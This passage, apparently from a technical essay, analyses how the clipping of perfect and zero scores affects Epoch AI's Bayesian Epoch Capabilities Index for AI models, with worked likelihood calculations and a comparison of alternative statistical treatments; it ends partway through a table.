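In Epoch's earlier least-squares fit, the limit would hardly have mattered. Minimizing squared error amounts to assuming normally distributed noise of constant size. If that noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a score of 0.999 is 1.12 times as likely under an expected score of 99% as under one of 95%, and an unmodified score of 1 is 1.13 times as likely. The pull on an expected score of 95% is 4.9 with a score of 0.999 and 5.0 with a score of 1, compared with 84 and infinity under the beta distribution.

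The beta model assumes less noise near the top, which explains part of this difference, but less noise alone wouldn't make the pull infinite. At an expected score of 95%, the beta model's standard deviation is 4.4 percentage points. A normal distribution with that fixed standard deviation would give a pull of about 26 at a score of 1, and almost the same at 0.999. The beta model is sensitive to the limit because its log density includes the logarithm of 1 − y, and squared error has no such term.

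Statisticians knew long before Epoch adopted the beta distribution that unusual observations can easily distort maximum-likelihood estimates in beta models. *Robust inference in inflated beta regression* (2026) notes that many studies mention this problem. In Ribeiro and Ferrari's data on 73 firms, three unusual firms had a disproportionate effect on the fitted curves. Clipping wasn't involved, because those firms didn't have scores of exactly 0 or 1.

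Kosmidis and Zeileis give an example much closer to Epoch's problem. In their data, 13 of 44 children had perfect scores on a test of reading accuracy. The analysis tested whether the relation between nonverbal IQ and reading accuracy differs between children with and without dyslexia. To make the perfect scores usable, Kosmidis and Zeileis replaced every score y by (y + u)/(1 + 2u), where u is a small number, as Smithson and Verkuilen had proposed. The proposed value of u for this data set is 1/86, which turns a score of 1 into about 0.989. They then repeated the analysis with values of u from a millionth to a tenth.

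The evidence for a difference between the two groups ranged from weak to strong, depending only on u, and was weakest when the adjusted scores were closest to the real ones. This adjustment differs slightly from Epoch's because it moves all the scores a little instead of only those at the ends. Almost a third of the children also had perfect scores. Still, the results show that the choice of adjustment can change a conclusion in real data, and that moving the scores closer to 1 doesn't necessarily strengthen the finding a researcher is interested in, even though it increases the influence of each perfect score.

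### How other scores limit the effect

A model's other scores, including the four between 0.1 and 0.9 that Epoch now requires, hold its estimate in place.

Consider a hypothetical model with scores of 50% on four benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. These scores alone put it at an ECI of 150. Now add perfect scores on one or three easier benchmarks, with the same slope and a difficulty of 120. At an ECI of 150 the model's expected score on these is 95.3%, so perfect scores are a little better than predicted. If the difficulties, slopes and noise levels stay fixed, the most likely ECI rises as follows:

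| Clipping limit | With one perfect score | With three perfect scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | +0.4 points | +1.1 points |
| 0.999 | +1.3 points | +3.0 points |
| 0.9999 | +2.0 points | +4.5 points |

With one perfect score, replacing Epoch's limit with 0.9999 changes the model's index score by 0.7 points, or less than three weeks of progress at the recent pace. With three, the change is 1.5 points, or between five and six weeks. These changes are far smaller than those for a perfect score taken alone, but they could still change the order of two models with similar scores. In a binomial model, one perfect score on a 45-question benchmark would add about 0.8 points, roughly midway between the results for limits of 0.99 and 0.999 and well below the result for 0.9999. A plain least-squares fit of the same scores would add less than 0.1 points at any of the three limits.

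The real fit estimates difficulties and slopes along with capabilities. The pull acts on the expected score, which depends on slope × (ECI − difficulty), so the fit can respond to a perfect score by raising the model's estimated capability, lowering the benchmark's difficulty or steepening its slope. The response depends on the rest of the data. If fifty other models have middling scores on the benchmark, those scores constrain its difficulty and slope, so the fit mostly adjusts the model's capability. If few models have taken it, its difficulty and slope may shift instead, which changes the estimates for every other model with a score on it.

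The limit can also affect a benchmark's estimated noise level. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to φ contains the term (1 − μ) × ln(1 − y), which falls by 2.3 × (1 − μ) with each nine added to the limit. A limit closer to 1 therefore pushes φ down and σ up. If a model gets a perfect score on a benchmark but its other scores hold its expected score there at 95%, the fit can partly accommodate this score by treating the whole benchmark as noisier. The benchmark then has less influence on all the models that took it, including those far from a perfect score.

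A new limit can also shift the raw capabilities of the two anchor models, and through them every other published score. Because of these indirect effects, the formula for a single score does not give the change in the published index. Measuring the total effect requires refitting the whole model with different limits.

### Scores of zero

The mathematics is the same at the bottom of the scale, because swapping y with 1 − y and μ with 1 − μ leaves the density unchanged. Epoch AI raises a score of 0 to 0.001, which has log-odds of −6.9. With a σ of 0.1, the threshold is an expected score of 4.2%, and a score of 0 favours an expected score of 1% over one of 5% by the same 9.1 to one. Lowering the limit to 0.0001 would again raise the ratio to 83 to one.

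A model can score 0 by failing every task on a very hard benchmark, or by doing no better than guessing on a multiple-choice test, since Epoch's rescaling turns the guessing rate into 0. In both cases, a lower limit closer to 0 pulls the expected score down, which makes the model look weaker or the benchmark harder.

The second possibility matters most for new benchmarks on which nearly all models still score close to 0. Ho and colleagues already thought their least-squares fit somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most scores lay on the flat lower part of the curve. Under the beta likelihood, the estimated difficulty of such a benchmark would also depend on the lower clipping limit. As later models begin to solve its tasks, this estimate affects how much credit they get for each score.

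## Which models have perfect scores, and what the November 2026 analysis found

In late 2025, scores near zero were more common than scores near 100% on three benchmarks for which Epoch AI published each model's results. The best result on GSM8K was GPT-4's 92%. GPT-5 had the best result on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, with 91%. No model scored above 27% on FrontierMath, and seven scores rounded to zero.

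A year later, the strongest models had reached the top of some benchmarks in the index. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model for such work, had scored 78.5%. OpenAI also reported that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, gives 97.6%, which would mean one mistake in 41 or 42 problems.

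OpenAI also announced a score of 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, but the index includes only the first two versions of ARC-AGI. If Epoch added the third, Astra's score would equal the clipping limit, so it would affect the fit in the same way as a perfect score.

The index may not use the ExploitBench score OpenAI announced, because Epoch AI lists ExploitBench among the benchmarks whose results it takes from outside leaderboards. Announced scores and outside ones can differ widely. On ARC-AGI-3, noze contrasts OpenAI's 99.9% with 63% from those who measure it.

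It is also unclear how well the perfect score measures capability. OpenAI mentions concerns that exposure to historical vulnerabilities may have affected benchmark results. According to noze, Astra's score fell from 100% to 39% on a version rebuilt without those vulnerabilities. The rebuilt version may also be harder for other reasons, but a model whose training data included a vulnerability could get a perfect score without being especially capable. The clipping limit then determines how much an inflated score affects the index.

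### How a score reaches 100%

Perfect scores are easiest to get on short tests. Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* describes a benchmark of 45 problems from three mock exams. In a single run, each problem is worth 2.2 percentage points. A model with a 98% chance of solving each problem would get all 45 right about 40% of the time, if its mistakes were independent.

Averaging over several runs makes perfect scores much rarer. Epoch seems to average for at least some models, because its 2025 table gives GPT-4 a score of 0.01 on this benchmark, and a single right answer in one run would give 0.022. Over four runs, the model with a 98% chance per problem would get all 180 answers right only about 3% of the time. Averaging over four runs also narrows the gap in log-odds between a clipped perfect score and the next-highest possible score, which rises from 3.8 (44 out of 45) to 5.2 (179 out of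 180).

Epoch's practice of keeping each model's best result has the opposite effect. Epoch AI combines results across settings, including thinking effort and the inference provider (the company whose computers run the model). It does this only for models with the same name and release date, so the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet stay separate.

How much a model is set to reason can greatly change its score. In Epoch AI's table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 22% on OTIS Mock AIME without extended thinking and 58% with the largest thinking allowance, so it makes sense to use the higher score. But o4-mini scored 19% on FrontierMath at medium effort and 17% at high effort, a difference that could easily be luck. When settings perform about equally well, keeping the best score mostly selects the luckiest run.

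A model with a 95% chance of solving each of 45 problems gets a perfect score in 10% of single runs. If Epoch tested it once at each of three equally good settings and kept the best result, the chance would be 27%. The beta likelihood doesn't account for the number of settings tried, so a perfect score counts the same whether it came from a single attempt or was the best of several.

Rescaling can also turn an imperfect raw score into a perfect one, such as the 57% that counts as 1 on the first version of FrontierMath Tiers 1–3. (On Tier 4, with an error rate of 40%, it would be 60%.) The result depends on how accurate the estimated error rate is. Suppose Epoch divides raw scores by 0.57, and a model solves every sound problem in Tiers 1–3 and none of the faulty ones:

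| Actual error rate | Raw score | Score after dividing by 0.57 | Score used in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 59% | 1.035 | 0.999 |
| 43% | 57% | 1 | 0.999 |
| 45% | 55% | 0.965 | 0.965 |

Clipping therefore also brings scores above 1 back into range. In this example, if the estimated error rate is off by two percentage points, a clipped perfect score becomes 96.5%, and its log-odds fall from 6.9 to 3.3.

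FrontierMath probably contributes few perfect scores in this way currently. If a model has results on both versions, the fit uses only the result from the corrected version. The old version matters mainly for models Epoch has not retested, and the 2025 scores were far from the maximum. Even GPT-5's 27% becomes 47% after rescaling.

The correction for guessing can't create a perfect score, but it moves scores just below 100% further from 100%. On a test with four options per question, a raw score of 100% stays the same and 99% becomes 98.7%.

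Scores that developers report for their own models have a different problem: developers may pick the results that make a model look good, and a perfect score is an obvious one to publish. Epoch AI acknowledges this bias and tries to limit it by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. It still relies on developers for scores on some benchmarks, including Cybench, a test of hacking skills, as well as the older benchmarks.

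### What the inclusion rule does

Epoch requires a model to have at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, which excludes models whose scores are nearly all at the ends of the scale. If the slope and σ are both 0.1 on every benchmark, four scores of 50% give an estimate of a model's ECI with a standard deviation of about 2 points. The standard deviation rises to 3.3 points with four scores of 10% or 90%, and to 10 points with four scores of 99%. A rule based only on the number of scores would treat all these models the same.

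The range applies to rescaled scores, so the raw scores that qualify differ between benchmarks. They run from 32.5% to 92.5% on a four-option test, and from about 6% to 51% on the first version of FrontierMath Tiers 1–3. Claude Opus 4.1's raw FrontierMath score of 7% in the 2025 table would qualify, because it rescales to 12%.

Keeping the best result can also leave a model with one fewer qualifying score. GPT-5 got 87% on OTIS Mock AIME at medium effort and 91% at high effort. Only the medium-effort score is inside the range, so GPT-5 would need four other scores if Epoch applies the rule after choosing the best result. An older model can have scores both above and below the range. GPT-4 (March 2023) got 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, and neither score would count towards the four.

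Epoch AI does not limit how many perfect scores a qualifying model can have, and it has no rule for removing benchmarks on which many models have reached the maximum score. A model with four middling scores and ten perfect ones would enter the index with all fourteen. A model with only perfect scores would not enter, which is sensible because its scores would set only a lower bound on its capability.

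### What Tim H's analysis claims

Tim H claims in the title of a LessWrong post that the new Bayesian index is sensitive to how Epoch clips scores of 100%. The post contains only that title and a link. The full analysis was not available, so the effect sizes here are illustrative calculations from Epoch's formulas, not Tim H's results.

The claim is mathematically plausible because the beta likelihood is highly sensitive to the limit. But the mathematics alone doesn't establish how large the effect is in the published index, because that depends on how many perfect scores the data contain and how well other scores constrain the estimates.

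Epoch's comparison of its old and new methods offers a little indirect evidence that perfect scores had a modest effect on most models stronger than GPT-4 at the limit Epoch used. The difference between 0.999 and 1 hardly affected the old least-squares fit, so if clipping at 0.999 had raised many strong models' scores by several points under the new method, those scores should have moved well away from the old ones. Bogaart and colleagues found an average change of only about 1 point for these models. Other changes in the method could have offset the effect, however, and the comparison doesn't show what would have happened with a limit of 0.99 or 0.9999.

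Epoch AI's documentation of 1 December doesn't explain why the limits are 0.001 and 0.999 or compare them with other limits. It's unclear whether Epoch was using the same limits when Tim H ran the analysis.

### Which models are most exposed

A perfect score moves an estimate most when the model's other results make it surprising. Take again the hypothetical model with four scores of 50%, which put it at an ECI of 150, and add one perfect score on an easier benchmark, with all slopes and noise parameters fixed at 0.1. The change in the model's most likely ECI depends on what the curve predicted for the easier benchmark:

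| Expected score on the easier benchmark | Limit 0.99 | Limit 0.999 | Limit 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +3.5 points | +5.5 points | +7.2 points |
| 90% | +1.5 points | +2.9 points | +4.0 points |
| 99% | −0.3 points | −0.1 points | +0.1 points |

If the model was expected to score 99% anyway, the choice of limit hardly matters, so a leading model's perfect score on an old, easy benchmark adds almost no information to the fit. The choice matters more for models that do unexpectedly well on a benchmark because they are specialised, met similar tasks in training, or were lucky.

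GPT-6 Astra could be one of them. If ExploitBench had a slope of 0.1 and Astra were 5 to 10 ECI points more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, Sol's score of 78.5% would imply an expected score of 86% to 91% for Astra, so a perfect score would be clearly better than predicted. Astra's results are also uneven. In the tables that noze discusses, it comes last on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions also included in the index. The index combines results like these into a single capability number, and the clipping limit affects how much weight the perfect score gets.

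The limit also matters less when a model has more scores on other benchmarks. When the expected score on the easier benchmark is about 95%, changing the limit from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 1.2 points if the model has two scores of 50%, 0.7 points if it has four, and 0.3 points if it has twelve. Leading models tend to be tested on many benchmarks, which reduces the effect on them. A model with twelve scores of 50% and a perfect score where the curve predicted 90%, which is closer to the guess about Astra, would gain about 0.5 points.

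Epoch's single-field indices need only two scores in the required range, so they may be more sensitive to perfect scores than the general index if they use the same likelihood and limit. The cybersecurity index includes many benchmarks that aren't in the general index, and some models qualify for it without having a general score. Those extra benchmarks could make estimates more stable or add more perfect scores.

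The width of the credible interval barely reflects this sensitivity. In the example with four scores of 50%, the 90% interval is about ±3.3 points without the perfect score. Adding a perfect score where the curve predicted 95% narrows it to about ±3.0 points. Changing the limit from 0.999 to 0.9999 then moves the interval up but hardly changes its width.

### How one score spreads through the joint fit

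These examples hold the benchmarks' properties fixed. In the joint fit, a new limit can also change those properties, which can in turn change the estimates for models that scored far below 100%.

A change in a benchmark's difficulty moves the estimates of all the other models in the same direction. Suppose a higher limit leads the fit to lower the benchmark's difficulty by 1 point, and another model scores 50% on this benchmark and on three others with the same slope and noise. Its score on this benchmark now implies an ECI 1 point lower, so its overall estimate falls by about 0.25 points.

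A steeper slope lowers the capability estimates of strong models and raises those of weak ones. With a slope of 0.10, a score of 73% places a model 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty and a score of 27% places it 10 points below. If the slope rises to 0.11, both distances shrink to about 9.1 points, even though neither model's score has changed.

If a surprising perfect score raises the noise parameter σ from 0.10 to 0.12, the benchmark's influence on every model's estimate falls by about 31%, because a mid-range score's influence is roughly proportional to 1/σ². For example, suppose a model's result on this benchmark implies an ECI 8 points higher than its three other results do. The benchmark raises the model's estimate by 2 points if all four benchmarks have equal noise, but by only 1.5 points after its σ increases to 0.12.

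The effects weaken as they pass from one benchmark to another. If a model's estimate falls by 0.25 points and it is one of 30 similarly informative models on another benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty should move by less than 0.01 points. On a new benchmark with only five models, the shift would be around 0.05 points. So the models most likely to move noticeably are those that were tested on the same benchmark as the model with the perfect score, when few other models were tested on it.

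Epoch's constraints on the raw scale cause further changes, but the conversion to ECI removes them. The slopes of all 59 benchmarks must multiply to 1, so making one slope 10% steeper relative to the rest requires lowering every slope by about 0.16%. The raw capabilities then stretch by the same proportion, which keeps the predictions unchanged.

If an anchor model's raw capability changes relative to the others, the conversion changes the published scores of the non-anchor models. Suppose a new limit raised GPT-5's raw capability by the equivalent of half an ECI point and left every other model's raw capability alone. GPT-5 would still have a published score of 150, but the distance between the anchors would now be 20.5 old points instead of 20, so every other model's published distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet would shrink by about 2.4%. A model at 174 would drop to 172.9, and one at 100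 would rise to 100.7.

GPT-5 may well have scores close enough to perfect for the treatment of perfect scores to matter. It got 91% on OTIS Mock AIME, and Epoch AI describes the problems in MATH Level 5, another benchmark in the index, as easier. Even if GPT-5 has no perfect scores, its estimated capability could change because a stronger model got a perfect score on a benchmark they share. In either case, the published table would show no change for GPT-5, only small changes for nearly every other model.

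## Other ways to handle perfect scores

Epoch could remove the problem by dropping perfect scores, but that would discard evidence and lower the estimates of the models that earned them. Statisticians have developed several ways to keep such scores. These methods differ mainly in what they assume a perfect score means, and therefore in how far it can raise a model's estimate.

The calculations below are again illustrative and assume a σ of 0.1. Most of them measure how strongly a perfect score favours an expected score of 99% over one of 95%. With clipping at 0.999, it favours 99% by about nine to one.

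### Shrinking scores towards the middle

Smithson and Verkuilen's adjustment, which Kosmidis and Zeileis varied in their reading-test example, is equivalent to

adjusted score = (y × (n − 1) + 0.5) / n

A perfect score becomes 1 − 0.5/n, a zero becomes 0.5/n, and everything in between moves a little towards 50%. In the original proposal, n is the number of observations, which was 44 in the reading data, one for each child tested. This choice of n makes little sense for the index, because every score Epoch added would move an old perfect score closer to 1 without any new information about that result. With the 1,324 scores of the 2025 fit, a perfect score would become 0.9996.

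Setting n to the number of questions on the benchmark is more sensible. A perfect score then becomes 0.989 on a 45-question test and 0.999, which is Epoch's limit, on a 500-question test. In effect, the rule adds half a mistake to every result. Going from one mistake to none then raises the log-odds by about 1.1 (the logarithm of 1.5/0.5) on a test of any length, whereas under Epoch's fixed limit it raises them by 3.1 on a 45-question test.

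With a beta likelihood, however, the rule gives short tests too little weight. A perfect score on 45 questions would be only 0.9 times as likely for a model with an expected score of 99% as for one with 95%, so it would be very slightly better evidence for the weaker model. This is because the fit treats the replacement score of 0.989 as an exact measurement. With an expected score of 99%, the beta distribution puts about three quarters of scores above 0.989, so 0.989 is a slightly low score for the stronger model.

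Kosmidis and Zeileis also note that they could reproduce Smithson and Verkuilen's published numbers by adjusting only the scores of 0 and 1. This adjustment is very close to what Epoch does.

### Counting right answers

A binomial likelihood needs no adjustment, and in the earlier 45-question example it gave a perfect score a moderate weight of 6.4 to one. But it gives perfect scores too much weight on long tests, because it assumes that luck is the only source of noise. On 500 questions, the same comparison gives about 900 million to one. No benchmark follows a one-number index that closely, since models also differ in what they are good at.

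A beta-binomial likelihood allows for this. It assumes that a model's true success rate on a benchmark varies around μ according to a beta distribution, and that luck then determines how many answers come out right. The probability of a perfect score is

P(all n right) = B(μφ + n, (1 − μ)φ) / B(μφ, (1 − μ)φ)

where B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b), and φ now describes only the noise that isn't luck. If the total noise stays at a σ of 0.1, a perfect score favours 99% over 95% by 3.9 to one on 45 questions and by 23 to one on 500. Epoch's nine to one corresponds to a test of around 160 questions.

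*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows how badly the plain binomial can perform when its assumption of independence fails. The paper addresses a different problem, estimating how often language models used as judges accept wrong answers, where repeated verdicts are correlated. The binomial interval for this error rate contained the value calculated from human labels in none of the 42 settings, while the beta-binomial interval contained it in 31. On one of the two datasets, the binomial intervals were about twelve times narrower than the beta-binomial ones.

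Count models are already used to evaluate AI. HiBayES, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses generalized linear models, which include binomial regression. It is meant especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

The main obstacle for the index is that Epoch would need a question count for each of its 59 benchmarks, and a count isn't always meaningful. If Epoch averages four runs of a 45-question test, there are 180 answers, but the four answers to each question aren't independent, so the right n lies somewhere between 45 and 180. Benchmarks that give partial credit have no count of right answers. Epoch could keep the beta likelihood for those and use the beta-binomial for the rest, but this would make the model more complicated.

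### Treating a perfect score as "at least this high"

Censoring is the standard approach when a measurement runs into the end of its scale. Instead of the density at one point, the fit uses the total probability of all scores from some cutoff c upward:

likelihood of a perfect score = P(score ≥ c)

This probability rises with ECI and then levels off. Unlike a clipped score, a perfect score could therefore never lower the estimate of a very strong model. Kosmidis and Zeileis similarly write that a perfect score on the reading test means that a child has enough ability to complete every task.

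With a beta distribution, though, someone still has to choose the cutoff, and that choice matters at least as much as the clipping limit. A perfect score favours 99% over 95% by 5.4 to one with a cutoff of 0.99, 46 to one with 0.999 and 418 to one with 0.9999. If Epoch censored at its current limit, perfect scores would become five times as strong in this comparison.

A natural cutoff, based on the length of the test, is half a question below full marks. For 45 questions that is 44.5/45, or 0.989, the same number as in the shrinking rule. But here the fit counts everything above the cutoff, and the ratio is 4.9 to one instead of 0.9 to one.

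Censoring needs no cutoff below 1 if the noise is normal. In the two-limit tobit model, which is common in economics, a hidden score can go above 1 or below 0 and is then recorded as 1 or 0. If the hidden score has mean μ and standard deviation s, the probability of a perfect score is 1 − Φ((1 − μ)/s), which is always finite. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

If the mean comes from Epoch's logistic curve, which never reaches 100%, at least half of the hidden scores lie below 1. Even an infinitely capable model would then get a perfect score only half the time, so the tobit would fit a saturated benchmark poorly. Kosmidis and Zeileis also criticise the tobit as less flexible than the beta distribution, because it can't reproduce strongly skewed scores.

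### Giving 0 and 1 their own probability

*Inflated Beta Distributions* (2007) defines a mixture in which a score is exactly 1 with probability α and otherwise follows a beta distribution. A version for zeros works the same way. *A general class of zero-or-one inflated beta regression models* (Ospina and Ferrari, 2011) extends this to a regression in which α can depend on explanatory variables.

The effect of a perfect score in such a model depends on what determines α. If α is the same for all AI models on a benchmark, a perfect score helps to estimate α but gives no information about capability. If α rises with ECI, a perfect score also informs the capability estimate, but each benchmark needs an extra intercept and slope for its perfect scores and another pair for its zeros. For 59 benchmarks, that adds 236 parameters, and the fit would have to estimate many of them from two or fewer perfect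 scores.

Kosmidis and Zeileis also object to the idea behind these models. Giving the lowest and highest possible scores their own probability is natural if a separate process produces them. But on a test, the same ability produces both 44 right answers out of 45 and a perfect score.

Ordered beta regression, which the political scientist Robert Kubinec developed, meets this objection by using one curve for everything. With η = slope × (ECI − difficulty), the probability of a perfect score is

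P(perfect) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(η − k)))

where k is a cutpoint that the fit estimates from the data, with a second cutpoint for zeros. If k is 3.9, a perfect score becomes an even chance when the curve stands at 98%, and it favours 99% over 95% by 2.4 to one.

However, scores just below 1 still use the beta density. With the same cutpoint, a score of 99.9% would favour 99% over 95% by about 4.2 to one, so it would be stronger evidence of capability than a perfect score. A score of 99.99% would be stronger still. Such scores are rare on short tests but can occur when Epoch averages over many questions or runs.

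Kosmidis and Zeileis's own model avoids this reversal. It stretches the beta distribution to run from −u to 1 + u, then treats values above 1 as 1 and values below 0 as 0. The probability of a perfect score is 1 − F((1 + u)/(1 + 2u)), where F is the cumulative beta distribution. When u is close to zero, the model is almost an ordinary beta regression, and as u grows, it approaches the tobit.

The amount of stretch, u, matters as much as a clipping limit does. A perfect score favours 99% over 95% on the underlying curve by 5.5 to one if u is 0.01 and by 46 to one if u is 0.001. Unlike with a clipping limit, the data provide evidence about u, because a larger u makes perfect scores more likely. Kosmidis and Zeileis give u an exponential distribution and estimate its mean, rather than choosing a single value.

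They tested the model on an experiment in which 385 students and 185 pairs of students decided how much to invest in a lottery. About 5% always invested everything and 1.5% never invested anything. An ordinary beta regression with Smithson and Verkuilen's adjustment somewhat exaggerated the effects, because it shifted its predictions towards 0 and 1 to fit these cases. For example, the estimated effect of including at least one male student was 0.46 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.38 in the stretched model. The ordinary beta model also fitted the tails poorly, while the stretched model and the tobit fitted well.

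This is probably the most principled of the boundary models for the index, but Epoch couldn't use it unchanged. It has one distribution of u for the whole data set and stretches both ends equally, but short benchmarks should produce more perfect scores than long ones. Epoch would need a separate u for each benchmark and perhaps for each end. The model is also harder to compute, because Epoch's sampler uses derivatives of the likelihood at every step, and for scores at the ends these involve generalized hypergeometric functions.

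### Normal noise on the raw score

Epoch could also return to the constant normal noise behind its old least-squares fit, which can use a score of 1 without adjustment but describes the scores poorly. If the standard deviation is 0.1 and a model's expected score is 99%, 46% of its results should lie above 100%. Constant noise also wastes information on reliable benchmarks, where the difference between 95% and 100% may be much larger than the noise. In the lottery experiment, Kosmidis and Zeileis found that plain normal regression gave slightly smaller effects than the tobit, a known bias when data pile up at the ends of a scale.

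If Epoch used normal noise that shrinks near 0% and 100% by its current formula, the earlier problem would return. As the expected score approaches 100%, the standard deviation approaches zero and the density at exactly 100% grows without bound. Epoch would have to set a minimum noise level, and the results for perfect scores would depend on it.

### The treatments side by side

The first two columns of numbers give the likelihood ratio for 99% over 95%. The last column is for the earlier hypothetical model with four scores of 50%, after adding a perfect score on an easier 45-question benchmark where the curve predicted about 95%.

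| Treatment | Ratio, 45 questions | Ratio, 500 questions | Added ECI points, 45 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping at 0.999 | 9.1 | 9.1 | +1.3 |
| Shrinking by test length | 0.9 | 9.1 | +0.4 |
| Binomial | 6.4 | about 900 million | +0.8 |
| Beta-binomial | 3.9 | 23 | +0.6 |
| Censored beta, cutoff half a question below full marks | 4.9 | 46 | +0.8 |
| Tobit | 1.5 | 1.5 | +0.2 |
| Normal noise | 1.1 | 1.1 | under +0.1 |

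The binomial, the beta-binomial and the censored beta all account for the test's length and treat a perfect score as something a strong model would often achieve. On the short test they add 0.6 to 0.8 points, about half as much as Epoch's limit. On a 500-question benchmark the beta-binomial would add 1.3 points, the same as Epoch's limit. So Epoch's limit of 0.999 looks reasonable for long benchmarks and too generous for short ones, at least when σ is 0.1.

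### Floors and ceilings in the four-axis index

The outside rebuild of the index with four skill scores also uses beta noise, so it has the same problem with scores of exactly 1. Its human data include two scores of 0.999, one for three volunteers on the visual test VPCT and one for a panel of people on ARC-AGI-2. Both look like perfect scores that its developers lowered to the limit Epoch uses.

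At the bottom of the scale the rebuild does something different. Epoch subtracts the guessing rate from each score before fitting, while the four-axis index puts it into the curve:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × logistic curve

Here g is the score a test-taker would get by guessing. On a test with four options, a result at chance level has log-odds of −6.9 after Epoch's rescaling and clipping. In the four-axis index, the score stays at 0.25, with log-odds of −1.1, far from the region where small changes have large effects. The four-axis index can also handle scores below chance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each, skilled people from other fields scored 21.9%, which would become negative under Epoch's rescaling.

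The developers suggest doing the same at the top as future work, by giving each benchmark a ceiling that is either fixed in advance or estimated from the data. They expect a ceiling to help separate saturation from extreme difficulty in the fit. It would also be a natural way to handle benchmarks with faulty questions, which Epoch currently handles by rescaling.

If a benchmark has a ceiling of 98%, even an infinitely capable model has an expected score of 98%. The likelihood of a perfect score clipped at 0.999 would then level off at high ECI values instead of peaking and falling. The clipping limit would still matter for weaker models, but less than it does without a ceiling. Each nine added to the limit would multiply the likelihood ratio between the ceiling and an expected score of 95% by about 5, compared with about 9 for the ratio between 99% and 95%.

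### The case for a fixed limit

Epoch AI's clipping is the smallest change that makes a beta likelihood usable with perfect scores. The same rule works for all 59 benchmarks, including exam-style tests, averages over several runs, partial credit and scores from leaderboards that don't report how many tasks they used. It requires only the table of scores, and it leaves every score between 0.001 and 0.999 unchanged, whereas shrinking changes nearly all of them.

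Independent work also provides some support for pairing a beta likelihood with a logistic curve. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) uses this pairing to analyse language models' results on individual questions, where the data are probabilities of success, such as the share of attempts that succeed. Estimating the questions' properties reliably took results from far fewer models with this pairing than with a version that used only right and wrong answers. Epoch's data are averages over whole benchmarks, so the result may not carry over fully, but it suggests that the beta model makes good use of scores between 0 and 1.

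None of this favours 0.999 over 0.998 or 0.9995. Epoch could keep its likelihood but set the limit for each benchmark by its number of questions, using 0.999 where that number is unknown. For a 45-question test, a limit of about 0.998 would give the same 3.9 to one as the beta-binomial. It wouldn't match the beta-binomial in every other comparison, but it would be closer than the present limit. The extra work would mostly be looking up test lengths.

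### Publishing results under several limits

Epoch could also keep its method and show how much the limit matters by fitting the index with limits of, say, 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 and publishing all three sets of scores. This would require only two more runs of the sampler and would capture the limit's indirect effects through difficulties, slopes and anchor models. Readers could also see whether the limit changes the probability that one model is ahead of another.

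Epoch couldn't choose the limit that gives the highest likelihood, because changing the limit changes the data. For a model with a very high expected score, a limit closer to 1 raises the density of a perfect score only because it moves the score to where the density is higher. For a related reason, Kosmidis and Zeileis compared likelihoods only between the tobit and their own model, the only two that give the exact values 0 and 1 a probability. A fairer test would hide some of the scores, predict them under each limit, and compare the errors in percentage points.

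If no limit predicts clearly better, Epoch could pool the draws from all three fits, so that the published intervals include uncertainty about the limit. In the earlier example with three perfect scores, pooling with equal weights would widen the model's 90% interval from about ±2.8 points to about ±3.6. Epoch would have to use its judgement to choose the weights and the range of limits. Including a limit of 0.99999, for example, would widen the interval further.

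## Which comparisons between models depend on the choice

A shift of one or two points can reverse the order of two models only if their scores are close. For the earlier hypothetical model with four scores of 50%, moving the limit between 0.99 and 0.9999 changed the estimate by up to 3.4 points. The shifts Tim H measured may be larger or smaller, but it is reasonable to allow for a margin of 1 to 3 points when reading the index.

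### Scores from two different fits

Epoch's recent scores for the leading models come from two different methods:

| Models | ECI | Date | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | 166, 164, 162 | September 2026 | Least squares |
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra | 174, 169 | 11 November 2026 | Bayesian |

The first row is from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. These scores almost certainly come from the old fit, because Astra's score was 166 in September and Epoch didn't announce the Bayesian method until 4 November. Mixing the rows gives wrong answers. For example, Fable 5.2 leads Astra by 5 points, but subtracting Astra's old score from Fable 5.2's new one would give a lead of 8.

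Clipping hardly mattered in the old fit, but the order in September was still uncertain because leads of 2 points are small compared with the scores' 90% intervals. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 (90% interval 158.7 to 164.4), and Claude Fable 5, the model before Fable 5.1, scored 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8).

New data alone can reverse a 2-point lead. In an Epoch AI table covering models up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. In the September 2026 table, they scored 153.1 and 153.3. Both tables predate the Bayesian fit, so readers had good reason to distrust 2-point leads before clipping became an issue.

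How the models compare also depends on the mix of benchmarks. Lee also reported scores for single fields. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. With more software benchmarks in the index, Fable 5.1 might have been ahead overall. On a separate measure from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra scored 7 points more than Sol and the same as Fable 5.1.

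### Probabilities in the new fit

Bogaart and colleagues reported a 72% probability that Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it leads Claude Fable 5.1. Both probabilities are conditional on the clipping limit, so we can't tell from the share of draws in which Astra leads how often it would lead under another limit.

An invented example illustrates how much the probabilities could change. Suppose the uncertainty about the gap between two models follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. Suppose also that the leading model's estimate shifts as it did for the hypothetical model with four scores of 50%, and that the other model's estimate doesn't change.

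| Probability at a limit of 0.999 | Leader's perfect scores | Limit 0.99 | Limit 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
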